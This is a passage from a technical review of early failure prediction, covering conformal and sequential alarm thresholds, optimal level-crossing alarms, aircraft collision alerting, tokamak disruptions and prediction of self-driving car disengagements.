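|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a wrong decision | 30 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 24 | 22 | 24 |

Here the best plan is to decide after the third step. Early methods waited until the classifier's confidence passed a threshold. A newer method, Economy, estimates the bottom row of the table for the current series. It sorts past series into groups, estimates which group the new series will belong to, and uses the classifier's past errors in each group to predict the cost of deciding at each later step. If no later step has a lower predicted cost than the present one, it decides now. Otherwise, it takes another measurement and recalculates. This slightly undervalues waiting, because it compares deciding now with deciding at the best single later step, even though new measurements can still change when the method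 decides.

Bondu and colleagues list several assumptions that limit this approach. Each series has a known final length and belongs to a single class, and a decision is final once made. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues add that a business case can end without notice, so waiting may lose the chance to intervene. They also object that early classification usually rewards early predictions of normal operation as much as early warnings, even though predicting early that a machine is healthy has no benefit in failure prediction.

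### Streams with no fixed end

A factory machine may run for years, so there is no complete series to classify and no last step to count back from. In *When to Classify Events in Open Time Series?*, Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2022) adapt early classification by predicting what will happen at one future moment at a time, such as whether the machine will fail at noon tomorrow. The predictor uses a fixed-length window of recent data and a separate classifier for each amount of time left before that moment. It can make its final prediction at any of these times, but the penalty for delay grows as the moment approaches.

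The test used hourly records from 100 machines over one year, with 761 failures. Each prediction could be made at any time from 50 hours before the target to 10 hours after it. Deciding at the first opportunity was best when the penalty for delay was high, and waiting until the last was a good strategy when it was low. A simple confidence threshold mostly switched between these two extremes. Economy and another adapted method made more use of the times in between, and had clearly lower overall penalties when the penalty for delay was low.

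These results are limited evidence about when to raise alarms, because the experiment applied a delay cost to every hour, including healthy ones. Fewer than one hour in a thousand contained a failure, so nearly all of the delay cost came from being slow to label healthy hours. Bondu and colleagues themselves point out that in predictive maintenance there is no urgency to detect the absence of a failure. For alarms, delay should add cost only by reducing the chance of preventing a real failure, as in the recursive rule above.

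### Delayed alarms in business processes

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested a simple rule that raised an alarm only after the estimated probability had stayed above a threshold for several consecutive events. They chose the threshold and the number of events (from one to seven) together to minimise the cost of past cases. Their data included loan applications that customers might turn down and traffic fines that might go unpaid. They tested a wide range of costs, some constant and others changing as a case progressed.

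On new cases, the delayed alarm almost never cost more than the immediate one and sometimes cut costs by 20 percent or more. The costs were usually identical because the tuning had chosen a delay of one event, which means no delay. Since the tuning can choose not to wait, the delayed alarm should do worse only if waiting lowered costs in past cases but raises them in new ones. The savings are therefore better evidence for waiting than the lack of harm is. They were most frequent when costs rose and fell over the course of a case.

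The same experiments tested separate thresholds for the early and late parts of a case, which should help when the cost or effectiveness of intervening changes during the case. Two thresholds did better than one in most settings, but not in all. For traffic fines with steadily changing costs and very expensive false alarms, the single threshold ended up so high that the system never raised an alarm, while the system with two thresholds raised some and cost more. Each additional threshold has to be estimated from limited data, so it may fit chance patterns in past cases.

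### How repeated checks produce false alarms

Because a running predictor can raise a false alarm at every step, even a low error rate adds up. At 1 percent per step, with independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm in a healthy episode of 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

To keep the rate to 5 percent of episodes, the rate per step would have to be about 0.026 percent, or one step in 3,900.

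The true share is lower because errors cluster. In the extreme case, where the predictor is wrong at every step of an episode or at none, the share is only 1 percent. A designer who doesn't know how the errors cluster can divide the acceptable rate per episode by the number of steps. For 5 percent over 200 steps, this gives 0.025 percent per step, which is safe for any pattern of errors but often much stricter than necessary.

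Probabilities that were exactly right given everything observed so far would need no correction for repeated checks. Suppose that 1 percent of episodes fail and that the alarm sounds when the probability of failure reaches 25 percent. With exact probabilities, at least a quarter of the episodes with an alarm would end in failure. Since only 1 percent of all episodes fail, at most 4 percent could have an alarm, no matter how many checks there are. This limit is not guaranteed for real predictors because their estimates contain errors. Among 200 noisy estimates, the first to cross a threshold is likely to be too high.

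### A threshold on the highest score

The most direct remedy comes from the lane-change study. The designer finds the highest failure score in each of a set of successful episodes and sets the threshold from those scores. These episodes must not be in the predictor's training data. A new successful episode then raises a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 such calibration episodes, the new episode's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 99 recorded scores therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from such rankings. The guarantee holds however poor the failure score is and however errors cluster within an episode. A 5 percent guarantee needs at least 19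 calibration episodes, because with fewer, even the highest recorded score is too low a threshold.

The guarantee holds only if new successful episodes come from the same conditions as the calibration episodes. A new camera, a different floor or an updated controller can invalidate it by raising the scores of successful episodes.

Even under the same conditions, the 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. By the binomial distribution, about one in 20 sets of 99 episodes gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 9 percent. A designer who has only one set and wants more certainty can use the second-highest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-highest. The true rate is then below 5 percent for about 96 percent of calibration sets, but the higher threshold delays alarms.

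### A threshold that changes during the episode

A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the most difficult part of a successful episode, which delays alarms everywhere else. Suppose a robot's scores in successful episodes reach 0.6 while it grasps an object but stay below 0.2 while it carries the object. With a threshold of 0.6, a failure during carrying triggers an alarm only once the score has climbed from 0.2 to 0.6. If that takes 20 steps, the alarm comes 20 steps later than it would with a threshold of 0.2 for carrying.

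Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a conformal band whose upper limit changes over time. They split their successful calibration runs into two groups and use one to calculate the average score at each time step and how far scores typically stray from it. For each run in the other group, they find the largest deviation above the average, relative to the typical deviation at that step. (Their appendix subtracts in the opposite order, which would measure drops in the score.) The 95th percentile of these largest deviations sets the height of the band. Since each run contributes only its largest deviation, the 5 percent limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however many steps it has.

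The band also requires new runs to follow the same timetable as the calibration runs. If a robot pauses for three seconds and then grasps the object successfully, its grasping scores are compared with the lower limit for carrying. Runs that vary in pace widen the band, which reduces the lead time the band was meant to preserve.

In some of Xu and colleagues' tests on real robots, a band calibrated under normal conditions flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, when the starting conditions changed. Calibrating a band for each new condition helped, but required successful runs from that condition.

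### Requiring several alarms

Persistence rules filter out brief peaks by raising the alarm only after several steps above the threshold, such as three of the last five. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, requiring two in a row cuts the share of healthy 200-step episodes with an alarm from 87 to about 2 percent. But if false alarms usually last at least three steps, the same requirement removes hardly any of them.

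Requiring extra steps above the threshold before raising the alarm shortens the lead time by at least that many steps, and by more if the score fluctuates. Suppose that, as a failure approaches, the score has an 80 percent chance of being above the threshold at each step, independently of the other steps. A rule that needs one step above the threshold takes 1.25 steps on average, while a rule that needs three in a row takes 4.8. A rule that needs three of the last five is quicker than one that needs three in a row because one low score doesn't restart the count.

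A persistence rule has no guarantee by itself, but conformal calibration can provide one. At least three of the last five scores are above a threshold exactly when the third-highest of the five is above it. The designer can treat this third-highest score as a new failure score, record its maximum in each successful run, and set the threshold as before. The 5 percent guarantee then applies to the persistence rule too.

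### Adding up evidence over time

Sequential tests combine many weak signs of failure instead of waiting for a single strong one. After each observation, the predictor calculates how much more likely that observation is in a failing run than in a healthy one, given the earlier observations, and multiplies a running product by this ratio. Across healthy runs, the product averages 1 at every step. If the alarm sounds when the product reaches 20, at most one healthy run in 20 will ever trigger it, however many steps the runs have, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.

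Suppose each observation in a failing run multiplies the product by about 1.35, which adds 0.3 to its natural logarithm. The product then reaches 20 in about 10 steps (3.0/0.3) and 100, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, in about 15. A guarantee five times as strict therefore shortens the lead time by only about 5 steps.

If a run starts well and goes wrong later, the product falls far below 1 during the healthy part and has to climb back before it can trigger an alarm. A cumulative-sum test avoids this by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The resets make false alarms more likely, because evidence can start to build up at any of the 200 steps. A threshold of 4,000 limits false alarms to 200/4,000, or 5 percent, of healthy episodes, but raises the delay in the example from 10 steps to about 28.

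These guarantees require an accurate model of how observations vary in healthy runs, including how each observation depends on earlier ones. Building such a model is realistic for a few sensor readings but much harder for video. An inaccurate model of failing runs doesn't cause extra false alarms, but it makes detection slower or less likely.

### What a false-alarm guarantee leaves out

A guaranteed false-alarm rate does not ensure high recall or a long lead time. A predictor that ignores the system and raises the alarm at the start of a random 5 percent of episodes meets a 5 percent limit, but it catches only 5 percent of failures. A predictor that raises the alarm only just before a crash can meet the same limit and catch every failure, but too late for the alarm to be useful.

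Xu and colleagues set their bands for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In simulation, the best score for each task averaged about 76 percent balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. If the false-alarm rate had been exactly 5 percent, recall would have been only about 57 percent.

A guarantee on recall requires examples of failures. Given 99 failing episodes, the designer can record the highest score each one reached while there was still enough time to respond, and set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest of these scores. At least 95 percent of new failures from the same conditions will then trigger an alarm in time, on average over calibration sets. This method doesn't limit false alarms, so if failing and healthy runs look much alike at that lead time, most healthy runs will trigger alarms too.

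### Bounds on both kinds of error

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, derive separate limits on missed failures and false alarms. They count at most one error per run, either an alarm in a successful run or no alarm before a failure. Because each run counts once, its many similar camera images don't distort the statistics.

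Their method uses PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained model can do on new cases than on its training data. It starts with a range of possible neural networks, the prior, chosen with separate data. Training on N environments then shifts this range towards networks that make fewer errors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments, the average error in new environments is at most

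training error + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)],

where D measures how far training has moved the range from the prior. For 10,000 environments and δ = 1 percent, the allowance is 2.2 percentage points if D is zero and 5.5 points if D is 50. A predictor that adapts closely to its training data therefore has a weaker guarantee. Unlike the simple conformal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, this one holds for all but a share δ of training sets.

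Farid and colleagues tested the method on a small drone that flies between obstacles using depth images. In simulation, the limit on total error was 12.8 percent and the actual error was 10.1 percent. When some obstacles were hidden behind others, the figures were 15.4 and 12.5 percent. They then made 30 real flights. Whenever the predictor stopped a flight, they repeated it without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The predictor caught all 11 crashes and raised false alarms in 3 of the 19 safe flights, though with so few flights this is only a rough check.

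Total error has the same weakness as plain accuracy when failures are rare. In an example by Farid and colleagues, 12.5 percent of runs fail, and no observation raises the probability of failure above 50 percent. The predictor with the lowest total error therefore never raises an alarm. For this reason, they also limit the two error rates separately and let the designer choose how much to weight each in training.

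The limit on missed failures becomes much looser as failures become rarer, because it includes the allowance from the formula above divided by roughly the share of runs that fail. An allowance of 2.2 points becomes about 9 points if a quarter of runs fail. If 1 percent fail, it becomes more than 200 points and the limit is useless. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time may need very many training runs. Their limits also assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, and their tests covered only short tasks.

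Even the limit on missed failures doesn't guarantee any lead time, because any alarm before the crash counts as a success. The drone needs about half a second, or ten camera images, to stop, so an alarm two images before the crash would count but come too late to save it. Farid and colleagues trained their network to recognise failures in advance, but the guarantee doesn't depend on whether it does. Counting late alarms as misses, as in the checkpointing studies, would solve this. Each flight would still contribute a single error, so the same proof would give a limit on the share of crashes without a timely warning.

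## How far ahead can failures of control systems be predicted?

Engineers often know the equations that govern a control system, such as those for how the water level in a tank responds to its valves. A predictor can then calculate the probability of a failure from those equations, without data from past failures. The failure is usually a level crossing, in which a monitored quantity such as a temperature, water level or speed passes a fixed limit.

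### The optimal alarm

De Mare (1980), in *Optimal Prediction of Catastrophes with Applications to Gaussian Processes*, defined an alarm as optimal if it detects crossings with a chosen high probability and raises the fewest possible false alarms. For a quantity y that must stay between −L and L, the optimal alarm sounds at step t if

P(|y| > L at some step from t + 1 to t + d, given all measurements up to t) ≥ P_b,

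where d is the length of the window and P_b the threshold.

Suppose that two patterns of measurements are equally common, and that a crossing follows the first 40 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. A rule that raises the alarm only after the first pattern detects twice as many crossings as one that raises it only after the second, with a quarter fewer false alarms. The best rule therefore raises the alarm whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds a threshold. If the equations are right, no other rule with the same measurements and the same false-alarm rate can detect more crossings. However, the rule is optimal for each step taken separately, so a warning at the start of the window counts no more than one at the end.

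Martin, at NASA, calculates the probability with a Kalman filter. The filter estimates the system's state and how uncertain that estimate is, and corrects both after each measurement. Projecting them forward gives a forecast and its standard deviation for every step in the window. The probability of at least one crossing can then be calculated from a multivariate normal distribution, because the system is linear and its noise is normally distributed.

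His test case is an artificial system that oscillates about once every 19.5 steps, driven by random noise, with a limit of 16 in either direction. His equations give y a long-run standard deviation of 10.6, so y is beyond the limit about 13 percent of the time. For a threshold of 20 percent, they also give these forecast uncertainties and alarm limits:

| Steps ahead | Forecast standard deviation | Alarm if the forecast reaches |
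|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 10.2 |

A forecast that y will be 12 at the next step is no cause for alarm, because it is unlikely to be wrong by 4. But if the same forecast is for five steps ahead, y has a more than 20 percent chance of exceeding 16.

The limits in the table come from one of Martin's two approximations, which checks each step separately. It misses cases in which several steps each have a 15 percent chance of a crossing and together have more than 20 percent. But it is faster than calculating the exact probability. On his computer, a check took 0.15 milliseconds instead of 9.5 milliseconds, and designing the alarm took under a minute instead of 81 minutes. Both approximations were almost as accurate as the exact alarm except when the limit was so low that y crossed it constantly.

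### Why the predicted value is not enough

A simpler alarm sounds when the predicted value reaches some level. Beckman, Holst and Lindgren (1990), in *Alarm characteristics for a flood warning system with deterministic components*, found that this alarm tends to sound too often or at the wrong time relative to the flood. Svensson, Holst and colleagues (1996), in *Optimal prediction of catastrophes in autoregressive moving-average processes*, simulated both this alarm and the optimal alarm, and judged the optimal one "far better".

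Lindgren (1985), in *Optimal Prediction of Level Crossings in Gaussian Processes and Sequences*, tested an alarm that allows for uncertainty by sounding when the forecast comes within a fixed number of standard deviations of the limit. This alarm tended to sound late. The optimal alarm, which also uses the expected slope at the crossing, located crossings earlier and more precisely.

In Martin's *Investigation of Optimal Alarm System Performance for Anomaly Detection*, an alarm based on the value predicted five steps ahead did worse than a "redline" alarm, which makes no forecast and sounds when the present value passes a level below the limit. Five steps is about a quarter of an oscillation, long enough for the value to cross the limit and return, so a forecast for the fifth step alone can miss a crossing at the second or third. The definition of the event also favoured the redline alarm,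 because it included crossings already under way among those to be predicted.

The optimal alarm beat both alternatives at every window length Martin tried, from 2 to 24 steps, but all three became less accurate as the window grew. In *Recent Results on "Approximations to Optimal Alarm Systems for Anomaly Detection"*, he asks how long the window can be if the area under the ROC curve must stay at or above 0.95. The answer for the optimal alarm is five steps. This figure again includes crossings already under way, which are easy to recognise, so the usable window for new crossings is probably shorter. (Martin's printed formula for the true-positive rate actually gives precision, but his calculated and simulated curves agree, so the slip probably affects only the text.)

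Nonlinear systems have no such formula. Grage, Holst and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the optimal alarm. The network came close on two linear systems for which they could calculate the optimal alarm, and gave satisfactory results on a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches.

### The optimal alarm on real flights

The alarm's advantage depends on how well the equations describe the system. In *Near Real-Time Optimal Prediction of Adverse Events in Aviation Data*, Martin and Das (2010) applied the alarm to recordings from passenger jets, for which they had no ready-made equations. They aimed to give the crew two seconds of warning to respond, with a false-positive rate below 5 percent.

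They first trained a regression model on data from normal flights to estimate an aircraft's true airspeed from 29 other recorded quantities. They monitored the difference between the estimated and actual airspeed and fitted a linear system to it. A large difference suggests that the aircraft is no longer behaving normally.

In a preliminary test, Martin and Das counted a failure whenever this difference crossed a set level, and shifted the labels by two seconds to test early warning. On data simulated from the fitted equations, the optimal alarm had an area under the ROC curve of 0.954, compared with 0.938 for a simple limit on the present value. On data from real flights, most of this advantage disappeared, and the areas were 0.905 and 0.901.

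In a test on a real violation, in which a pilot flew faster than 250 knots below 10,000 feet, neither the optimal alarm nor the simple limit raised a false alarm. The optimal alarm flagged 62 percent of the time in violation, and its first correct alarm came 63 seconds after the violation began. The simple limit flagged 57 percent, and its first correct alarm came after 71 seconds. A sequential test for increased variability flagged 80 percent and sounded as soon as the violation began, but had a false-positive rate of 10 percent.

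The result is weak evidence for early prediction because it comes from a single flight. The aircraft was already too fast when the test data began, so no method could have given advance warning.

### When looking ahead adds nothing

Mahmood and Tran's sensor checks both its present estimate and its forecasts for the next H steps. They also ask when a forecast can raise an alarm that the present estimate would not.

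The theorem depends on how the monitored quantity evolves. In some systems, its expected next value is the present value times a fixed non-negative number, whatever the rest of the system's state. The temperature in the worked example behaves like this, with a factor of 0.95. Looking ahead then adds nothing at any horizon. The forecast only moves towards the average and becomes less certain, so if the sensor's estimate of the present value isn't certain enough, a forecast of a later value won't be either.

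In every other linear system the theorem covers, there are states in which the forecast justifies an alarm but the present value doesn't. For example, a swinging weight may be well inside its limit but moving outwards quickly, so a forecast that includes its speed can predict that it will cross the limit. The same is true of a quantity whose factor is negative, because a very low value now implies a high one at the next step.

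The theorem assumes a stable, linear system with Gaussian noise and a sensor that has a correct model and has settled into steady operation. The limit must also lie where a forecast for the distant future is undecided; otherwise, the alarm would eventually be always on or always off.

The theorem shows that useful states exist but not that the system often reaches them, so Mahmood and Tran simulated three systems in addition to the simple and oscillating ones described earlier. The last column of the table shows how much of the longest-lasting pattern in the system's state remains after five steps.

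| System | Chance of an alarm before the crossing, H = 1 | H = 5 | Remaining after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (one variable, factor 0.9) | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.59 |
| Fast-decaying | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.33 |
| Intermediate | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.59 |
| Slow-decaying | 0.104 | 0.241 | 0.77 |
| Oscillating | 0.346 | 0.524 | 0.77 |

The scalar system gains nothing, as the theorem implies. The fast-decaying system could gain in principle, but its state fades so quickly that the forecasts are almost never confident. The oscillating system, which has the same dynamics as Martin's example, gains most. Its improvement levels off after about five steps, which is again roughly a quarter of an oscillation.

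The comparison reflects differences in the systems' limits as well as their dynamics. The limit was 0.3 long-run standard deviations above the average for the scalar system, about 0.5 for the oscillating one and 0.75 for the rest. The systems also cross these limits often, whereas most failures are infrequent. The figures are a form of recall, so they don't count the false alarms that came with the earlier warnings.

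Lead time also allows the system to send an alarm repeatedly over the unreliable wireless link. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, an alarm first sent j steps early gets through in time with probability 1 − pʲ. With p at 30 percent, one attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 97 percent of the time. In the simulations of the oscillating system, a five-step horizon gave about 1.5 times as many timely alarms as a one-step horizon on a good link and 1.9 times as many on a very poor one.

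Mahmood and Tran recommend reacting to the present value alone whenever their test shows that looking ahead is redundant. Their theorem assumes that an alarm requires more than 50 percent confidence, so the advice applies only to such alarms. The cost rule often gives a much lower threshold. At a threshold of 30 percent, for example, the temperature forecast can justify an alarm while the present value is still just below the limit. The theorem also considers one future step at a time, while the optimal alarm combines all the steps in its window. In a long window, the chance of at least one crossing can be high even when no single step is likely to be over the limit.

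### Forecasts with a conformal region

Many control systems are too complicated to describe with exact equations, but a neural network can learn to forecast their movements. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) adds a guarantee to such forecasts. STL, or signal temporal logic, is a formal language for requirements such as "the drone always stays at least one metre from the wall". Each requirement has a margin, which is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. A drone that gets no closer than 1.4 metres to the wall has a margin of 0.4 metres.

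The monitor forecasts the rest of the trajectory, predicts the margin, and subtracts an allowance for error set by conformal calibration on recorded trajectories. If the predicted margin was too high by more than 0.5 metres in only 5 percent of those recordings, the allowance is about 0.5 metres. A predicted margin of 0.8 metres then means that the drone will keep a margin of at least 0.3 metres, with about 95 percent confidence. A predicted margin of 0.2 metres gives a lower bound of −0.3 metres, so the monitor can't confirm that the drone will be safe.

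This doesn't mean that the drone will fail. To predict a failure with the same confidence, the monitor needs an upper bound below zero, which it can calculate from errors in the other direction. If zero lies between the two bounds, the monitor can't predict either success or failure with that confidence.

Lindemann and colleagues give a second algorithm, which puts a region around each future state and then finds the worst margin these regions allow. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the first algorithm "accurate" and the second "interpretable". The regions show when and where the system might break the requirement, but they usually make the verdict more cautious.

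The regions widen with the horizon as forecast errors grow, and they widen further if the monitor has to be right about every step at once. In the temperature example, suppose that the machine is at its average temperature and the monitor wants 95 percent confidence that it will stay below the limit of 2 for ten steps. Dividing the 5 percent allowance equally, as with repeated checks, leaves 0.5 percent for each step. The upper edge of the region is then 2.58 standard deviations above the forecast:

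| Steps ahead | Upper edge of the region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 2.06 |

At ten steps the region extends past the limit, so the monitor can't confirm that the machine is safe, even though the true chance of exceeding the limit within ten steps is at most 2 percent. If operators treated this undecided verdict as an alarm, at least 98 percent of the alarms at this temperature would be false.

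If the monitor waits for a confident prediction of failure, its alarm comes too late. The lower edge of the one-step region passes 2 only when the present temperature is about 2.95, well after the failure has begun. In this system, the cautious monitor either raises many false alarms or gives no warning.

The first algorithm would confirm that the machine is safe at its average temperature, because it needs an allowance only for the largest excursion in the whole trajectory, rather than for a separate error at each step. But no calibration method can reduce future noise, so a confident prediction of failure still comes late.

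Some of the width comes from covering every possible path with a single region. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) considers systems that can continue in several ways. For instance, a robot approaching a pillar may pass it on the left or right. A single region that covers both paths also covers the pillar, so the monitor can't rule out a collision. Using a separate region for each path could exclude the pillar.

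Other monitors use logic to reach a verdict, without estimating probabilities. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) combines a predictive monitor with a check that the system follows its model. It measures lead time as the number of events between the predictive monitor's definite verdict and the point at which the same conclusion becomes explicit in the record. In 27 runs, the predictive part took 1.64 milliseconds per event. The monitor gives a definite verdict of failure only when every continuation the model allows would break the requirement, so the verdict can't be a false alarm if the model is right. For the same reason, it often comes too late to prevent the failure, unless someone can intervene in a way the model leaves out.

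### Aircraft on conflicting courses

Designers of aircraft collision alerts have to balance the same errors, but they must also consider that the avoiding manoeuvre may fail or even cause a collision. For each possible alert time, James Kuchar's system operating characteristic curves show the probability that the alert is unnecessary (the aircraft would have passed safely without it) and the probability that it is successful (they pass safely after the pilot responds).

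Suppose, with invented numbers, that two aircraft are approaching each other at the same altitude and need at least 50 metres of vertical separation when they pass. Their predicted vertical separation is zero, but each second until they pass adds 2.5 metres to its standard deviation. After an alert, one pilot takes five seconds to respond and then climbs at 10 metres per second. The normal distribution gives:

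| Time of the alert before passing | Unnecessary alerts | Successful alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 62% | 99.9% |
| 30 s | 50% | 99.6% |
| 20 s | 32% | 98% |
| 15 s | 18% | 91% |
| 10 s | 5% | 50% |

Moving the alert from 40 to 30 seconds before the aircraft pass each other avoids many unnecessary alerts and hardly reduces safety. Moving it from 15 to 10 seconds leaves half of the aircraft too close. At five seconds the pilot has no time to climb, so the alert makes no difference.

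Designers of alerting systems trade lead time against accuracy in different ways. One kind of system alerts when an aircraft leaves its expected path, as the Precision Runway Monitor does for aircraft landing on parallel runways. Another waits until a forecast shows a specific hazard, so that few alerts are unnecessary. A third alerts just before the available escape manoeuvre becomes unsafe, however uncertain the conflict still is.

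The second and third approaches can be incompatible. For at least 95 percent of alerts in the example to succeed, the alert must come at least 17 seconds before the aircraft pass. For at most 20 percent to be unnecessary, it must come no more than 15.6 seconds before, so no alert time meets both requirements. A modest improvement in the forecast can make them compatible. If the aircraft share their intended routes with each other, and this reduces the uncertainty from 2.5 to 2 metres per second, any alert time between about 15 and 19.5 seconds before they pass meets both requirements.

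The example assumes that pilots always comply. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task similar to flying while a display warned them of conflicting traffic. As false alerts became more common, they complied less but performed the flying task better. The study nevertheless concludes that a higher false-alarm rate is justified, because systems that tend to miss conflicts appear harmful. To apply this result to Kuchar's curves, a designer would have to measure compliance at each alert time and lower the success rate accordingly.

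### Plasma instabilities and time scales

A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma in a ring. Instabilities can cause a disruption, in which the plasma loses confinement and releases its energy onto the walls within milliseconds. An alarm can trigger an injection of gas or frozen pellets that spreads the energy more evenly. No person can react within milliseconds, so the response is automatic and the lead time only has to cover machine delays.

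Suppose, again with invented numbers, that taking a measurement and sending the alarm takes 2 milliseconds, opening a valve takes 8, and the gas takes another 5 to reach the plasma. The required lead time is then 15 milliseconds. If an instability grows exponentially and the sensors first detect it at 1 percent of the size that causes a disruption, the warning time is ln(100), or about 4.6, times the instability's growth time (1/λ), by the same logarithmic formula as for a chaotic system.

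An instability with a growth time of 5 milliseconds gives 23 milliseconds of warning, which is enough time to respond, but a growth time of 2 milliseconds gives only about 9. Making the sensors ten times as sensitive would add 4.6 milliseconds, for a total of 13.8, which is still too little. The more sensitive sensors would help only if the valve also opened slightly faster.

The time to compute an alarm is negligible for a flood warning, but here it matters too. In the slower case, 8 milliseconds remain after the response. Martin's exact probability took 9.5 milliseconds per check on his computer, which would use up that margin, while his approximations would use hardly any of it.

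Although 23 milliseconds is short for a person, it is a long lead time for this plasma because it is 4.6 times the instability's growth time. Martin's five-step window covers only a quarter of one oscillation, however long each step lasts. The assumed instability grows steadily once it starts, so its early size largely determines when the disruption will come. In the oscillating system, new noise at every step can still reverse a rise before the value reaches the limit.

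## How far ahead can failures of self-driving cars be predicted?

The alarms in the previous section relied on equations for how the system moves. No such equations exist for a city street, where the next few seconds depend on what other people decide to do, so researchers train predictors for self-driving cars on recordings instead. They have tried to predict three different events:

| Event | Who was driving | Longest distance tested | Share of failures in the test |
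|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement, when the car or its safety driver ends automated control | BMW's prototype cars | 7 seconds | 50% |
| Misbehaviour, meaning a crash or a departure from the road | Simulated cars | About 6 seconds | About 6% |
| Collision or near-collision filmed by a dashcam | People | 1.5 seconds | 50% |

A predictor that works well for one of these events may be of little use for another. A disengagement can happen without any danger, a simulated car may crash in rain that a real car would handle, and a collision recorded by a dashcam may not involve automation.

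### What a disengagement records

Kuhn treats disengagements as failures because crashes of test cars are too rare to learn from. In an automatic disengagement, the car hands back control because it has broken a safety requirement, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles or a minimum confidence in the objects it has detected. The safety driver can also disengage the car manually by taking over when the situation seems unsafe. These labels take no extra effort to collect, since a test car needs a safety driver anyway.

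A model that predicts automatic disengagements partly learns when the car's own safety rules will trigger them. If engineers raised the minimum distance from 10 to 15 metres, the same drives would contain more failures, and some failures would occur earlier.

Manual disengagements matter more for a car without a safety driver, because the car would have kept driving in those situations. Kuhn pooled manual and automatic disengagements, so his results don't show how well he could have predicted the manual ones alone. He suggests separating them in future work.

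Disengagement records also miss some failures. If neither the safety system nor the driver notices a mistake by the car, no disengagement follows, and the recording may be counted as an example of successful driving.

The recorded time of a failure can also be misleading. In one of Kuhn's examples, the car planned to move into the left lane seven seconds before the disengagement. It stayed in the right lane, planned sharper and sharper turns, and finally planned to stop, when the driver took over. If the failure is the missed lane change, it began several seconds before the takeover, and an alarm in between detected a failure already under way. This may be common, since the cars on average began to brake harder about six seconds before a disengagement.

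### Predicting disengagements from three kinds of data

Kuhn's recordings come from six months of test drives on city streets and motorways around Munich, at all times of day and in rain, snow and fog. He extracted 2,549 disengagements, kept the ten seconds before each, and drew the same number of ten-second sequences at random from undisturbed driving. He used 80 percent of the sequences for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for testing, so the test set had 255 sequences of each kind. (For the planned paths described below, he added another month of drives, which brought the total to 2,624 disengagements.)

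He trained three predictors, each of which examines the last three seconds and updates its failure score ten times a second:

- The state predictor uses the car's speed, steering angle, rate of turning, and forward and sideways acceleration.
- The image predictor uses four greyscale camera images taken one second apart. Subtracting each image from the next gives three difference images, which Kuhn combined as the colour channels of a single picture. Moving cars and pedestrians stand out in it, while most of the unchanging road disappears. An image-recognition network then classifies the picture.
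- The path predictor uses the route the car plans for the next three seconds, which it recalculates ten times a second. A car that can't settle on a manoeuvre may keep changing its plan while it still drives straight ahead. In the last four seconds before a disengagement, the planned paths were on average almost twice as curved as in undisturbed driving.

The combined predictor averages the three failure scores, an approach called late fusion. Kuhn preferred it to a single network that takes all the inputs because such a network might have learned to rely on the images alone.

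| Input | Average accuracy over the last seven seconds | Area under the ROC curve | Disengagements predicted seven seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 78.8% | 0.852 | Over 75% |
| Planned path | 79.6% | 0.872 | – |
| Images | 85.1% | 0.915 | Over 82% |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | Over 86% |

At seven seconds, the combined predictor had a false-positive rate below 15 percent. The test included about 260 disengagements, so the 86 percent figure is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The gap between the state and path predictors is too small to draw a conclusion from. The state predictor also adds almost nothing to the other two, which reach 88.8 percent without it.

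The path predictor did better when the disengagement was at least three seconds away, and the state predictor did slightly better in the last three seconds. Signs of trouble appeared in the car's plans before they appeared in its movements, so recording the plans makes it possible to predict failures earlier.

Kuhn could test predictions only up to seven seconds ahead, because each recording lasts ten seconds and the predictors need three seconds of data. Accuracy had fallen so little at seven seconds that the predictors would probably still have some skill at longer lead times.

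Smoothing could shorten the warning in use. Kuhn averages the failure scores from the last three seconds to remove brief peaks, and predicts a failure when the average passes 0.5. If the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as a junction comes into view, the average takes 1.5 seconds to reach 0.5. The test at seven seconds doesn't include this delay, because the average restarts with each recording and so contains no lower scores from earlier in the drive.

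### Dangerous moments or difficult places

The predictors lose little accuracy as the lead time grows to seven seconds, perhaps because they recognise difficult places more than developing failures. Kuhn drew the undisturbed sequences at random instead of matching them to the disengagements. A predictor can therefore score well by telling a crowded junction from an open road, and the junction already looks crowded seven seconds before a disengagement.

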